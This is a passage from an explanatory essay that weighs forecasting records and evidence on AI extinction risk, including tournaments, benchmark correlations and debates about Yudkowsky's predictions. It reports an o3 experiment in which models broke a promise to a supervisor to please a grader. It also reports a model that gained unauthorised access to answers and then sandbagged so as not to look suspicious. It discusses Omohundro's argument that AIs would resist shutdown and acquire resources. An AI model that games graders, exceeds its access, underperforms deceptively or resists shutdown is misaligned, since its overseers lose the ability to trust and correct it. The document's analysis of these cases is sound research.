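combined ratio = 65^(1 / (1 + 3*ρ*))

The formula is exact only in an idealised case where the results follow bell curves, are all equally correlated, and separate the two views equally well. With no correlation it gives the full 65, but even a moderate correlation of 0.5 removes most of this apparent evidence, reducing the figure to 5.3. A correlation of 0.75 gives 3.6, and a perfect correlation gives 2.8.

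Nobody has measured this correlation directly, but research on AI test scores suggests it is high. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analysed the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, and found that a single underlying scale accounted for 90% of the variation. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) examined more recent models and found a figure of 79.4%. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts it at about half.

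Epoch AI also compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median correlation of 0.68 for pairs in the same category and 0.79 for pairs in different categories. It warns that such figures depend on which models are included, because newer models trained with more computing power tend to do better at everything. This weakness matters less here than it would for most purposes, because the general improvement over time is what the forecasters misjudged.

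The Olympiad has the largest ratio of the four, but the result was partly luck. Systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than any problem AI had solved. The contest usually has two hard problems, but the 2025 contest had only one. In a typical year the same systems might have missed gold, and the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast would have looked much better.

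### What the AI results do to the risk estimate

A simple way to allow for the common cause is to count it once, using the largest single ratio, 3.7. An onlooker who began at even odds between the two groups then has 79% confidence in the experts' view. That is a large change, but the onlooker's estimate of the risk changes much less. If *w* is the confidence in the experts' view, then

blended risk = *w* × 3% + (1 − *w*) × 0.38%

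The blended risk of extinction from AI by 2100 is about 1.7% with even odds on the experts and about 2.4% with 79% on them. Wrongly using the full ratio of 65 would raise it only to about 3%. The correlation between the results therefore greatly affects how much to trust the experts but has very little effect on the blended risk.

The blended risk stays low because it combines only two estimates, neither above 3%. Alexander put the risk at 33% before he saw the tournament's results, and at 20% to 25% afterwards. If the onlooker gives 10% weight to an estimate like Alexander's original 33% and splits the rest evenly between the two groups, the blended risk is nearly 5% before accounting for any of the AI results. The choice of whose views to include affects the blended risk more than all four results do.

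An onlooker could also use the results to revise the superforecasters' own estimate. Faster progress makes early human-level AI more likely, and the organisers asked superforecasters what they would think if it arrived by 2070. Their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose to 1%, still only a third of the experts' unconditional figure. Superforecasters already gave about a 75% chance that human-level AI would exist by 2100, and the experts gave 87%. The two groups mainly disagreed about whether it would then kill everyone, and scores on mathematics tests are at best indirect evidence about that.

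### Accuracy and views on risk

Moving from 1.7% to 2.4% also assumes that each group's AI forecasts and its extinction forecast come from the same view, so that accuracy on the first is evidence for the second. One of the tournament's results casts doubt on this. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the near questions with their beliefs about long-term risks, including extinction, all the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant.

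The most accurate participants were neither noticeably more worried about distant risks than the others nor noticeably less. If the skill behind good near forecasts also improved people's judgement of distant risks, these participants should on average have been closer to the truth, and their estimates should have differed noticeably from the others' unless the truth happens to lie near the average opinion. A participant's good score therefore gives little reason to prefer that participant's estimate of the risk. If someone thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that the AI results are relevant to which group is right on extinction, the blended risk rises from 1.7% to about 1.9%, rather than to the 2.4% it would reach if the results were certain to be relevant.

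The ratio of 3.7 may also be a poor comparison of worried and unworried forecasters, because it compares AI experts with superforecasters, and some superforecasters, such as McCluskey, were worried about AI. A reader's comment on the Institute's 2023 announcement quotes the Institute's report as finding "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least concerned about AI. Experts and superforecasters also gave nearly the same forecasts for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY in 2030, although they had differed over the earlier scores. The AI results may therefore favour people who follow AI closely, whether or not they are worried about it.

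Karger and colleagues similarly found that people who were strongly concerned about AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but their short-range forecasts were not especially extreme. The suggested explanation is that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when they are less likely to be proved wrong soon. This may well be true, and it would apply to confident forecasts of low risk as much as to alarming ones.

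But the correlation may also be zero because the two sides expected much the same things in the near term. Two people can agree about what AI will do in the next three years and disagree about what far more capable systems would do decades later. Their near-term forecasts will then be equally accurate, whichever of them is right about the distant future. If so, the zero correlation doesn't show that skill at near forecasts is useless for distant ones.

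Part of the disagreement may be about how fragile the world is, rather than about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023 that participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for engineered diseases and nuclear war. A language model's score on MMLU can't test beliefs about how fragile the world is.

### How much weight the zero correlation can bear

With 169 participants, a correlation has to be about 0.15 or larger to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The tournament could therefore have missed a weak relationship between accuracy and beliefs about risk. It could also have missed a fairly strong one, because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely. Luck in the scores shrinks any correlation with them:

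observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill. Nobody knows what it was in this tournament. If it was 0.25, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would appear as only 0.15, which would be borderline statistically significant.

The accuracy scores are also limited because they combined all the subjects. Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, so a participant who forecast AI unusually well and climate technology badly would have received an ordinary score. A correlation between accuracy on AI alone and beliefs about AI risk would be more relevant, but the AI questions are few and depend on the same underlying trend, so the correlation would mostly reflect who happened to guess that trend correctly.

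There were also few experts on AI. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI timelines with the Institute, reports that only five domain experts estimated the chance of human-level AI by given dates, and the 87% for 2100 comes from those five. Nine gave a date for a related milestone. If similarly few answered the benchmark questions, one or two people could have changed the ratios considerably. The experts also weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42% of all the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

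The longest gap between a forecast and a known result was about three years, while the extinction forecasts reach 78 years ahead. Prieto's analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament, published by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead were worse than those less than a year ahead. This is some evidence that accuracy doesn't drop sharply as soon as the horizon lengthens, but it covers an increase of only about a year, far less than the increase from three years to 78.

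Questions about distant events also differ in kind from questions about near ones. Alexander noticed that where past data were plentiful, as with global warming or how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency, experts and superforecasters gave similar and sensible answers. They began to disagree about things that had never happened, such as an attack with an engineered disease that kills a tenth of humanity. Much of the skill in forecasting near events lies in finding and extending past data, and there are none for extinction caused by AI. Sarma and colleagues likewise warn that good calibration on short-term, well-defined questions need not carry over to long-term, vague ones.

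Extinction forecasts also involve very small probabilities, which few of the near questions tested. In the Institute's survey of the public, people who expressed the chance of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. An employee of the Institute thought that the tournament's participants would have been less affected, because most experts had already formed an opinion and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. That is plausible, but their three-year record can't confirm it, because a superforecaster may be very good at telling a 20% chance from a 40% chance but have had almost no practice in telling 0.4% from 3%.

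Instead of waiting for the outcome, the organisers tried scoring participants on how well they predicted one another's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The scores measure knowledge of other people's opinions, though the result seems to favour the less worried side. If most of the group were wrong about AI, participants could score well by predicting the majority's mistaken forecasts.

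## The record of predictions about AI risk

In the XPT, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about extinction. Past predictions about AI risk should be more relevant, but no AI has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale that the most worried forecasters expect. People therefore have to judge those forecasters mainly on their smaller predictions.

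### Why nobody can mark an extinction forecast as correct

A forecast of human extinction can be proven wrong but never confirmed, because no one would be alive to confirm it. The reverse holds for forecasts that humanity will survive. Mueller's list of failed prophecies of doom would therefore contain no successful prophecy of extinction even if some of the prophets had judged the danger well.

Survival still provides a little evidence. If one forecaster puts the risk at 10% per decade and another puts it at 0.1%, each safe decade lowers the odds of the higher estimate against the lower by only about a tenth. At that rate, halving the odds takes about 66 years. Some philosophers would give survival even less weight, arguing that nobody could have observed the alternative.

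Human survival past a forecast's date counts much more against the forecast if it was confident. If someone gives a 95% chance of extinction by 2030 and people are still here in 2031, their survival favors a forecast of almost no risk over that one by about twenty to one. But the most confident risk claims tend to have a condition instead of a date. Yudkowsky expects that AI much more capable than people would almost certainly kill everyone if developers built it with anything like today's methods. Until someone builds such a system, each passing year is evidence about timelines but hardly any about this claim.

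The asymmetry applies fully only to extinction. If an AI disaster killed a million people, the survivors could credit whoever had warned of it. The absence of such a disaster counts a little against anyone who expected one by now.

### Omohundro's "drives"

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm. One of his examples was a machine designed only to play good chess. It would play better with more computing power, so it would have a reason to acquire more. It can't play if someone switches it off, and it will play less if someone gives it a different goal, so it would have reasons to prevent both. The same reasoning works for almost any goal. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and predicted that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have them "unless explicitly counteracted".

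In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues considered it nearly certain that an AI of ordinary design could develop the drives Omohundro predicted. They thought the stronger claim, that such an AI very likely would develop them, needed assumptions that Omohundro had not supported.

Omohundro had to assume, for instance, that AIs wouldn't turn down power, money and self-improvement, although many people do. If an AI can have any motive a person can have, it might turn them down too. He also expected AIs to turn their goals into a utility function, a single scale that ranks every outcome. He relied on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which implies that others can exploit an agent whose choices don't fit such a scale. But people's choices don't fit one, and people rarely lose money to the same trick repeatedly. An AI might also have a reason not to adopt a utility function, since it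 could permanently lose values that the scale left out. And the drives are dangerous only if they are strong enough to override an AI's other aims.

Armstrong and colleagues gave some credit to Omohundro's argument about AI drives because critics had often proposed easy ways to remove the danger, and believers had found a flaw in each one. This is weak evidence, because the believers were judging objections to their own theory. Overall, Armstrong and colleagues considered the drives useful as a warning to designers and as a simplified model, like supply and demand curves in economics, but not as proof of what must happen.

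Researchers can now test some related ideas on real systems. Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research looked for "reward-seeking" in versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). A reward-seeking model bases its behaviour on what its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers, seems to reward, even if users or developers want something else.

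Researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then received a coding task in which it had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the work. A version from late in o3's training broke the promise in 87% of runs after the first set of documents and in 9% after the second. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. The models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences about coding style, though this trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

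Several explanations are possible, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | As reinforcement learning continues | When no grader has power over the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model pleases graders to protect some other goal, as Omohundro's reasoning suggests | Grader-following rises | Grader-following stops |
| The model pursues reward for its own sake | Grader-following rises | Behaviour is hard to predict |
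| The model imitates stories about scheming AIs | Little change | Little change |
| The model responds more strongly to any invented document | Documents about users and leaders have more effect too | No particular change |

The results count against the last two explanations. Grader-following rose during training, but when the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership and didn't mention the grader, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little between stages. Suppose this pattern had a 60% chance under each of the first two explanations and a 15% chance under each of the other two. It would then favour either of the first two over either of the others by four to one, but it wouldn't favour Omohundro's explanation over reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues counted both as reward-seeking and did not try to distinguish them.

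The promise experiment didn't test whether the models resisted shutdown or tried to acquire resources, the drives people worry about most. Omohundro's weak claim was already nearly certain, so the results could add little support for it. His strong claim now has slightly more support, because there is experimental evidence that ordinary training can produce a system that puts something else above its developers' wishes, which is one of the things the claim requires.

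Another of Omohundro's predictions fits the evidence less well. He expected almost all advanced systems to protect their measure of success from corruption, since a machine that valued good chess would gain nothing from a false score. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A system devoted to doing the task well would have had no reason to do this. The case doesn't clearly contradict Omohundro's prediction, because the score was the developers' measure of success and perhaps not the model's own. But it suggests that today's models don't single-mindedly pursue their assigned goals.

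### Language models and human values

Researchers at MIRI used to illustrate the danger of AI with stories about instructions being followed too literally. In an essay by Yudkowsky, someone trying to rescue their mother from a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and a genie throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, his colleague Nate Soares used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares said this was "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes.

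GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, rarely behaved like this. It usually did what its users meant, and it gave reasonable answers to moral questions. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He distinguished three problems:

1. getting an AI to understand human values;
2. getting a statement of those values that people can inspect and use, such as a program that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would;
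3. getting an AI to act on those values.

Matthew Barnett accepted that MIRI had never considered the first problem the hard part and that GPT-4 did not solve the third. His argument was about the second problem. An AI that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent, but people can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and get a usable answer. Barnett thought MIRI had expected this to be difficult and that GPT-4 was well on the way to doing it.

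Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger all told Barnett he had misunderstood them. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because it makes them harder to put into an AI's preferences. He compared better predictions of human values to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if anyone could build the machine. Bensinger said MIRI had never seen a program that states human values as an important part of the problem. Another reply was that a short program could telephone a random person and ask what is good, but nobody thinks that would make AI safe.

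Soares and Barnett both quoted the same paper by Soares. Soares cited its abstract, where he had written that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". Barnett cited another sentence, where Soares had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett also cited a reference page, probably by Yudkowsky, about a function that could take a complete physical description of the universe and calculate the universe's true value to people. According to that page, such a function would probably solve "the whole problem". That is a far higher standard than answering moral questions in text, so GPT-4 doesn't meet it.

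Judging by these quotations, MIRI's researchers had warned about both the second and third problems, and Barnett is right about part of the history. Bensinger has also conceded that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-4 does so early. Suppose someone who thought the second problem was very hard gave a 10% chance that a system like GPT-4 would appear before superintelligence, and someone who thought it was easier gave 50%. GPT-4 is then five-to-one evidence against the view that the problem is very hard, at least if an ordinary person's standard of judgement is good enough.

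It is much weaker evidence about the third problem, on which MIRI's risk claim now mainly depends. One commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. The challenge is fair, because a claim about what an AI cares about is a forecast only if some observation could count against it. The experiment on o3 shows what such an observation might be. The late version had learned from the documents that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and it broke its promise even when its written reasoning acknowledged the conflict. A model can therefore represent what its developers want and do something else, as MIRI had warned, although this one had not had the training meant to prevent that.

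Yudkowsky considers the success of language models a small reason for optimism and the opacity of deep learning a much larger reason for pessimism.

A year after his original post, Barnett restated the argument in a form that is easier to test. He wrote that around 2015, many people who worried about AI expected developers to give a general AI a fixed goal, which it would then pursue to a literal and disastrous extreme. Language models don't usually treat instructions this way, and that expectation has lost a good deal of support. Badly chosen goals are still a concern, though. When o3 broke a promise in order to satisfy a grader, it was pursuing a flawed target that came from its training, not from anyone's instructions.

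The argument also produced a new forecast. Barnett asked for something that people can do when judging values but that models would still be unable to do by, say, 2028. Soares did not expect the next generation of models, if trained only on data up to 1990, to come up with the indirect methods that researchers have proposed for giving a superintelligence its goals, such as having it work out what people would want if they knew more. He added that this was only a loose test of the ability in question.

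### Garfinkel's review of Yudkowsky's forecasts

Many people defer to Yudkowsky because he helped to develop the arguments for AI risk and has probably thought about them for longer than anyone else. In 2022 he began to say publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, argued that people should give this estimate no more weight than those of other intelligent people who have studied the subject at length. He supported this with six examples from Yudkowsky's past. Two were forecasts with clear outcomes:

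- In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the world would arrive by 2010. He expected it to cause human extinction unless superintelligence came first.
- In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

The third example came from a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement that would find a few deep insights and use little computing power to build an AI able to reprogram itself and rapidly transform the world. Ben Garfinkel thought this would very likely prove wrong. Events since then mostly support him, because the leading systems have needed enormous and fast-growing amounts of computing power. Yudkowsky's idea that AI would accelerate its own development looks better than it did in 2022, now that Lifland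 and colleagues estimate that AI makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, although Anthropic is a huge company rather than the small team he imagined. Hanson did not foresee deep learning either, and he had praised Cyc, a project that now looks like a dead end.

The remaining examples are harder to score. Garfinkel thought the arguments of the early 2010s had too many gaps to justify Yudkowsky's estimate of an around 50% chance of doom. He also criticised Yudkowsky for relying on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and for apparently never taking his own misses into account. Whether these were mistakes depends on how good the arguments were, which the two men dispute. Garfinkel later said he might remove the example about the theorem, because commenters had shown him a more favourable way to read it.

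Garfinkel had warned readers that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a fuller review would make Yudkowsky look better. He had come across them while reading old papers and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, and wrote down the ones that came to mind first. Critics still objected, and one compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly high-school essay. They also pointed out that Yudkowsky had long ago disowned his early writings, and that the 2001 forecast included the words "only a guess". Garfinkel replied that very few people in their early twenties conclude that a technology will soon kill everyone and start an organisation to prevent it.

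A search for failed predictions would find some in almost anyone's past, so these two are weak evidence about how often Yudkowsky is wrong. They are better evidence against the belief that his record is exceptionally good, which Garfinkel kept encountering and wanted to correct. The nanotechnology forecast is also unusually similar to his present forecast about AI. Suppose 40% of bold thinkers who habitually exaggerate danger have such an episode in their past, compared with 15% of equally bold thinkers who don't. The episode would then be about 2.7 times as likely if Yudkowsky has the habit as if he doesn't, though his age at the time and the way Garfinkel selected the examples should both reduce that ratio.

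Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident but thought Garfinkel had drawn the wrong conclusion. He argued that counting failed predictions favours people who contribute nothing new, because those who never make big claims are never caught out. Ngo wrote that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for original work. He would correct Yudkowsky's probabilities for overconfidence but still give his general view a lot of weight. Garfinkel answered that the first person to take a theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true.

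They disagree partly because they want to use Yudkowsky's opinion for different things. Someone deciding which ideas to study can learn a lot from an original thinker whose probabilities are too high, but someone dividing money between AI safety and pandemic prevention needs accurate ones. One commenter attributed to Yudkowsky a 99.99% probability that AI will kill everyone, and noted that preventing pandemics would then matter in only one future out of 10,000. If the probability were 50%, preventing pandemics would matter in half of all futures.

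Even a large correction for Yudkowsky's record may leave a high estimate of risk. Ngo considered whether Yudkowsky's probabilities might be twice what they should be. Halving a 90% risk of extinction gives 45%, still about ten times Garfinkel's own estimate, a low-to-middling single-digit percentage for this century. Garfinkel's examples are a reason to discount Yudkowsky's confidence, but they barely change the probability that advanced AI is dangerous, because the quality of Yudkowsky's arguments does not depend on his record.

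### GPT-2 and crying wolf

Critics also accuse AI companies and safety researchers of raising false alarms. They often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company withheld the full version because of concerns about misuse, which many people summed up as "too dangerous to release". It then released increasingly large versions, including the full one in November. *GPT-2 full release* (2019), a post on an anonymous blog, is a typical reaction. The blogger had been worried in February but now admitted to being mostly wrong, because "the internet did not collapse".

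That verdict was premature, since the full version of GPT-2 had only just come out and had had little time to do harm. Seven years later the evidence is much better. Anyone can still download GPT-2, companies have released far more capable models, and GPT-2 has caused no disaster. OpenAI's caution can hardly explain this, because it delayed the full release by only nine months. Narayanan and Kapoor found that a later fear, that AI would manipulate elections, has not materialised either.

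Anyone who was confident that GPT-2 would cause serious harm was badly wrong. But a company may reasonably delay a release because of a 10% chance of serious harm, and the absence of harm barely counts against such a low estimate. GPT-2's harmlessness is also weak evidence about much stronger systems, because someone who fears those systems could easily have expected GPT-2 to be safe. The GPT-2 case is still more relevant than the coffee story Alexander criticised, because it is at least about AI.

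Alexander answers the charge of crying wolf in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* with a story about a drug of unknown strength. A cautious person warns that 100 mg might not be safe, but the people taking the drug are fine. The same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. They decide the cautious person is a fraud, take 1,000 mg, and die. Alexander concludes that when something is bound to happen eventually, a warning that it might happen now is not a failed prediction just because it hasn't happened yet.

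He is right about the logic, but the safe doses are still evidence. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that the drug is harmless at all four doses, and that otherwise each dose is equally likely to be the first deadly one.

| Doses survived | Chance that the drug is harmless | Chance that the next dose kills |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 12.5% |
| One | 57% | 14% |
| Two | 67% | 17% |
| Three | 80% | 20% |

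After three safe doses, the chance that the drug is dangerous at all has fallen from 50% to 20%, so the critics are right to worry less about the drug in general. Yet the next dose is more dangerous than the first one was, because if any dose is deadly, it must be the one that is left. Both changes depend on the assumptions. If the smallest dose had been the most likely to be deadly, surviving it would have made the next one look safer.

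The story also depends on the person having warned only that each dose might be deadly. Someone who had given each of the first three doses a 70% chance of killing would have given only a 2.7% chance of surviving all three. Survival would then be about 37 times as likely if the drug were harmless as it was under that person's forecasts. OpenAI's decision about GPT-2 resembles the cautious warning, while Yudkowsky's forecast about nanotechnology was closer to the confident one. Critics who list both as false alarms without checking how probable each forecaster said the harm was can't tell how much either should count.

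## Agreeing on the test before the outcome is known

A believer and a sceptic who argue over old forecasts can each pick the cases that suit them. If they instead agree on the questions and grading rules, and record their own probabilities, before the outcomes are known, neither can choose questions for their results. The recorded probabilities also give the likelihood ratio directly, so nobody has to guess later what either view would have predicted. This answers the weak form of the selection objection, which is that anyone who offers a record must show that the choice of cases did not determine the verdict.

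### Why old forecasts rarely qualify

In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser tried to learn from past forecasts how well people can predict ten or more years ahead. He examined existing reviews of such forecasts and commissioned a new one that aimed to cover at least 400 forecasts. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of these reviews.

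Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that excelled only at chess would count. If so, the forecast came true in 1997, but on a stricter reading it failed. Another 1964 forecast was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, and its accuracy depends on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources that reviewers found disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

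Past forecasts would have other faults even if they had all been precise. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and hardly anyone recorded what a rival or a simple rule would have predicted for the same question. Without a second probability, we can't calculate a likelihood ratio, and a forecast that came true may just have been easy. Forecasters also had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known studies ever went back to check them.

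The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems in a long study of political forecasts. He asked questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same, so he could compare experts with random guessing. Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy had declined toward chance on forecasts five years ahead. Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found a smaller decline than Tetlock's wording had led him to expect.

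Some of Tetlock's questions ran for 25 years, and he and his colleagues published results for them in 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on at least some types of question, experts looking 25 years ahead were more accurate than a simple extrapolation from past frequencies, though much less accurate than they had been over two years or less. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, gives their Brier score at 25 years as 0.07, which he calls not terrible. That score alone is weak evidence of skill, because if 7.5% of the events happened, someone who gave each a 7.5% chance would also score about 0.07. The comparison with extrapolation is better evidence that the experts had some skill. However, the study covered what Tetlock and his colleagues call "slow-motion variables" in world politics,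 and AI has not been moving slowly.

### One question between two rivals

In late 2021 Yudkowsky debated the future of AI with Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who expected progress to be smoother and more predictable than Yudkowsky did. They looked for a near-term event on which their views differed, and found one in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano recorded their forecasts in a 2022 post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano also wrote that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, a factor of two.

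AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, which AI Forecast Ledger marks as a hit. The likelihood ratio is at least 0.16 / 0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour, so someone who gave the two men even odds beforehand would now give Yudkowsky about 67%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour.

Questions like this settle disagreements slowly because neither man thought gold was likely. If 16% were the right probability, about one such question in six would favor Yudkowsky, and each of the others would count slightly against him. He would need about 130 independent questions like it, on average, to build a lead of a hundred to one. The ratio was also small because the two men's forecasts were fairly close. The XPT's superforecasters gave 2.3%, so the gold result favors Yudkowsky's 16% over their forecast by about seven to one.

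Sempere is disappointed that the 2021 debates did not lead to "a string of $100k bets". He takes this as a sign that some views about AI's future can't be refuted until it is too late, and imply too little about the next few years for anyone to bet on them.

### Ranges that are too narrow

In late 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini set up a public quiz with thirty questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question asked what percentage of human competitors the best AI system would beat in a programming contest, and respondents gave ranges they were 90% confident in. No possible answer fell within more than half of these ranges, so the respondents had failed as a group more than a year before the question came due, although any of them could have guaranteed a correct range by answering "0 to 100".

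Carlini found similar overconfidence across the whole quiz, among both people who expected AI to take everyone's job and people who thought it was a fad. Narrow ranges at least make the test strong, because someone who rules out most outcomes at 90% confidence loses heavily if one of them happens.

A question can also build in its author's expectations. In the quiz, Carlini capped the answers to one question at $3 trillion, and a good number of people put the figure for 2030 at the cap or would have exceeded it. He later thought he should have set the cap higher. Fixing a question early prevents people from tailoring it to the result, but the question may then leave out outcomes its author didn't imagine.

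### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, the largest continuing attempt to record rival views. It launched in November 2025 with 339 experts, including AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part, and participants explain their reasoning. Some survey waves focus on a disputed mechanism. According to the institute, the fourth asked about things that should change if AI begins to speed up AI research.

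The institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can see who changes their mind. In spring 2026 it repeated a question from the first wave about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where credit cards are at level 7 and agriculture at level 9. According to the institute, the average forecast of those who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The two groups had disagreed noticeably in 2025 but nearly agreed nine months later.

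LEAP also includes the grading rule in the question. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals at almost all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AGI will count as achieved when more than half of the panel agree that it exists. The median expert gives an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100 and, if it does, expects it in 2050. The rule prevents any one forecaster from changing the standard later, but a future panel could still apply the definition more strictly or more loosely than today's members expect.

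The tenth wave ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026 and asked about AI's possible benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that panellists made separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. By the same forecasts, American life expectancy in 2100 would be 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress, and life satisfaction would hardly change in either case.

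Such conditional forecasts show what experts think AI can do, separately from how fast they think it will improve. But they are poor evidence for a track record, because only one of the scenarios can happen and nobody can score the forecasts for the others. These particular forecasts also can't be scored for decades.

Fixed questions haven't prevented disputes about what the answers mean. An early LEAP question asked experts what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that a rapid scenario best matched reality. Their average answer was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers objected that the two were different. The average would also be 23% if every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", even though none of them would expect that scenario to win the vote. The institute corrected its wording. Good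 Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) similarly argues that the institute's blog post on a later wave made superforecasters sound much more bullish about AI's forecasting ability than its full report did.

### Sceptics and worried experts look for a shared test

In the XPT and in LEAP, the organisers choose the questions. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried having people who disagreed about AI risk find the questions together, a method psychologists call adversarial collaboration. It recruited eleven sceptics about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people who were seriously worried, most of them AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject. The median sceptic gave a 0.1% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million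 years. The median worried participant gave a 25% chance.

Over eight weeks they read each other's arguments, debated online and met in pairs for video calls. Their main task was to find "cruxes", questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their estimates of the risk. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each one, participants gave the probability of a "yes" and their estimate of the risk if the answer was yes. The organisers then worked out the estimate for a "no" from the rule that the two must average to the person's present estimate:

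present risk = P(yes) × risk if yes + P(no) × risk if no

The table shows group medians for five of the questions, as Rosenberg and colleagues report them.

| By 2030 | Sceptics: chance of yes | Worried: chance of yes | Sceptics' risk if yes / no | Worried group's risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% / 23% |
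| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 5% | 30% | 1% / 0.02% | 28% / 17% |
| Respected alignment researchers change theirs | 3% | 20% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 6% / 32% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 20% | 10% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 20% / 24% |
| American economic growth averages more than 4% a year | 10% | 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 25% / 25% |

The METR question was the best one for bringing the sides together. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. This is surprisingly little, given how much the groups' probabilities for a yes differed. A result can strongly favour one view of the next few years and still leave the disagreement about 2100 almost unchanged. A yes would favour the worried group's near-term expectations by 25 to one, but the median sceptic would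 then raise their estimate of the risk only to 1%, while the worried group would stay at about 25%.

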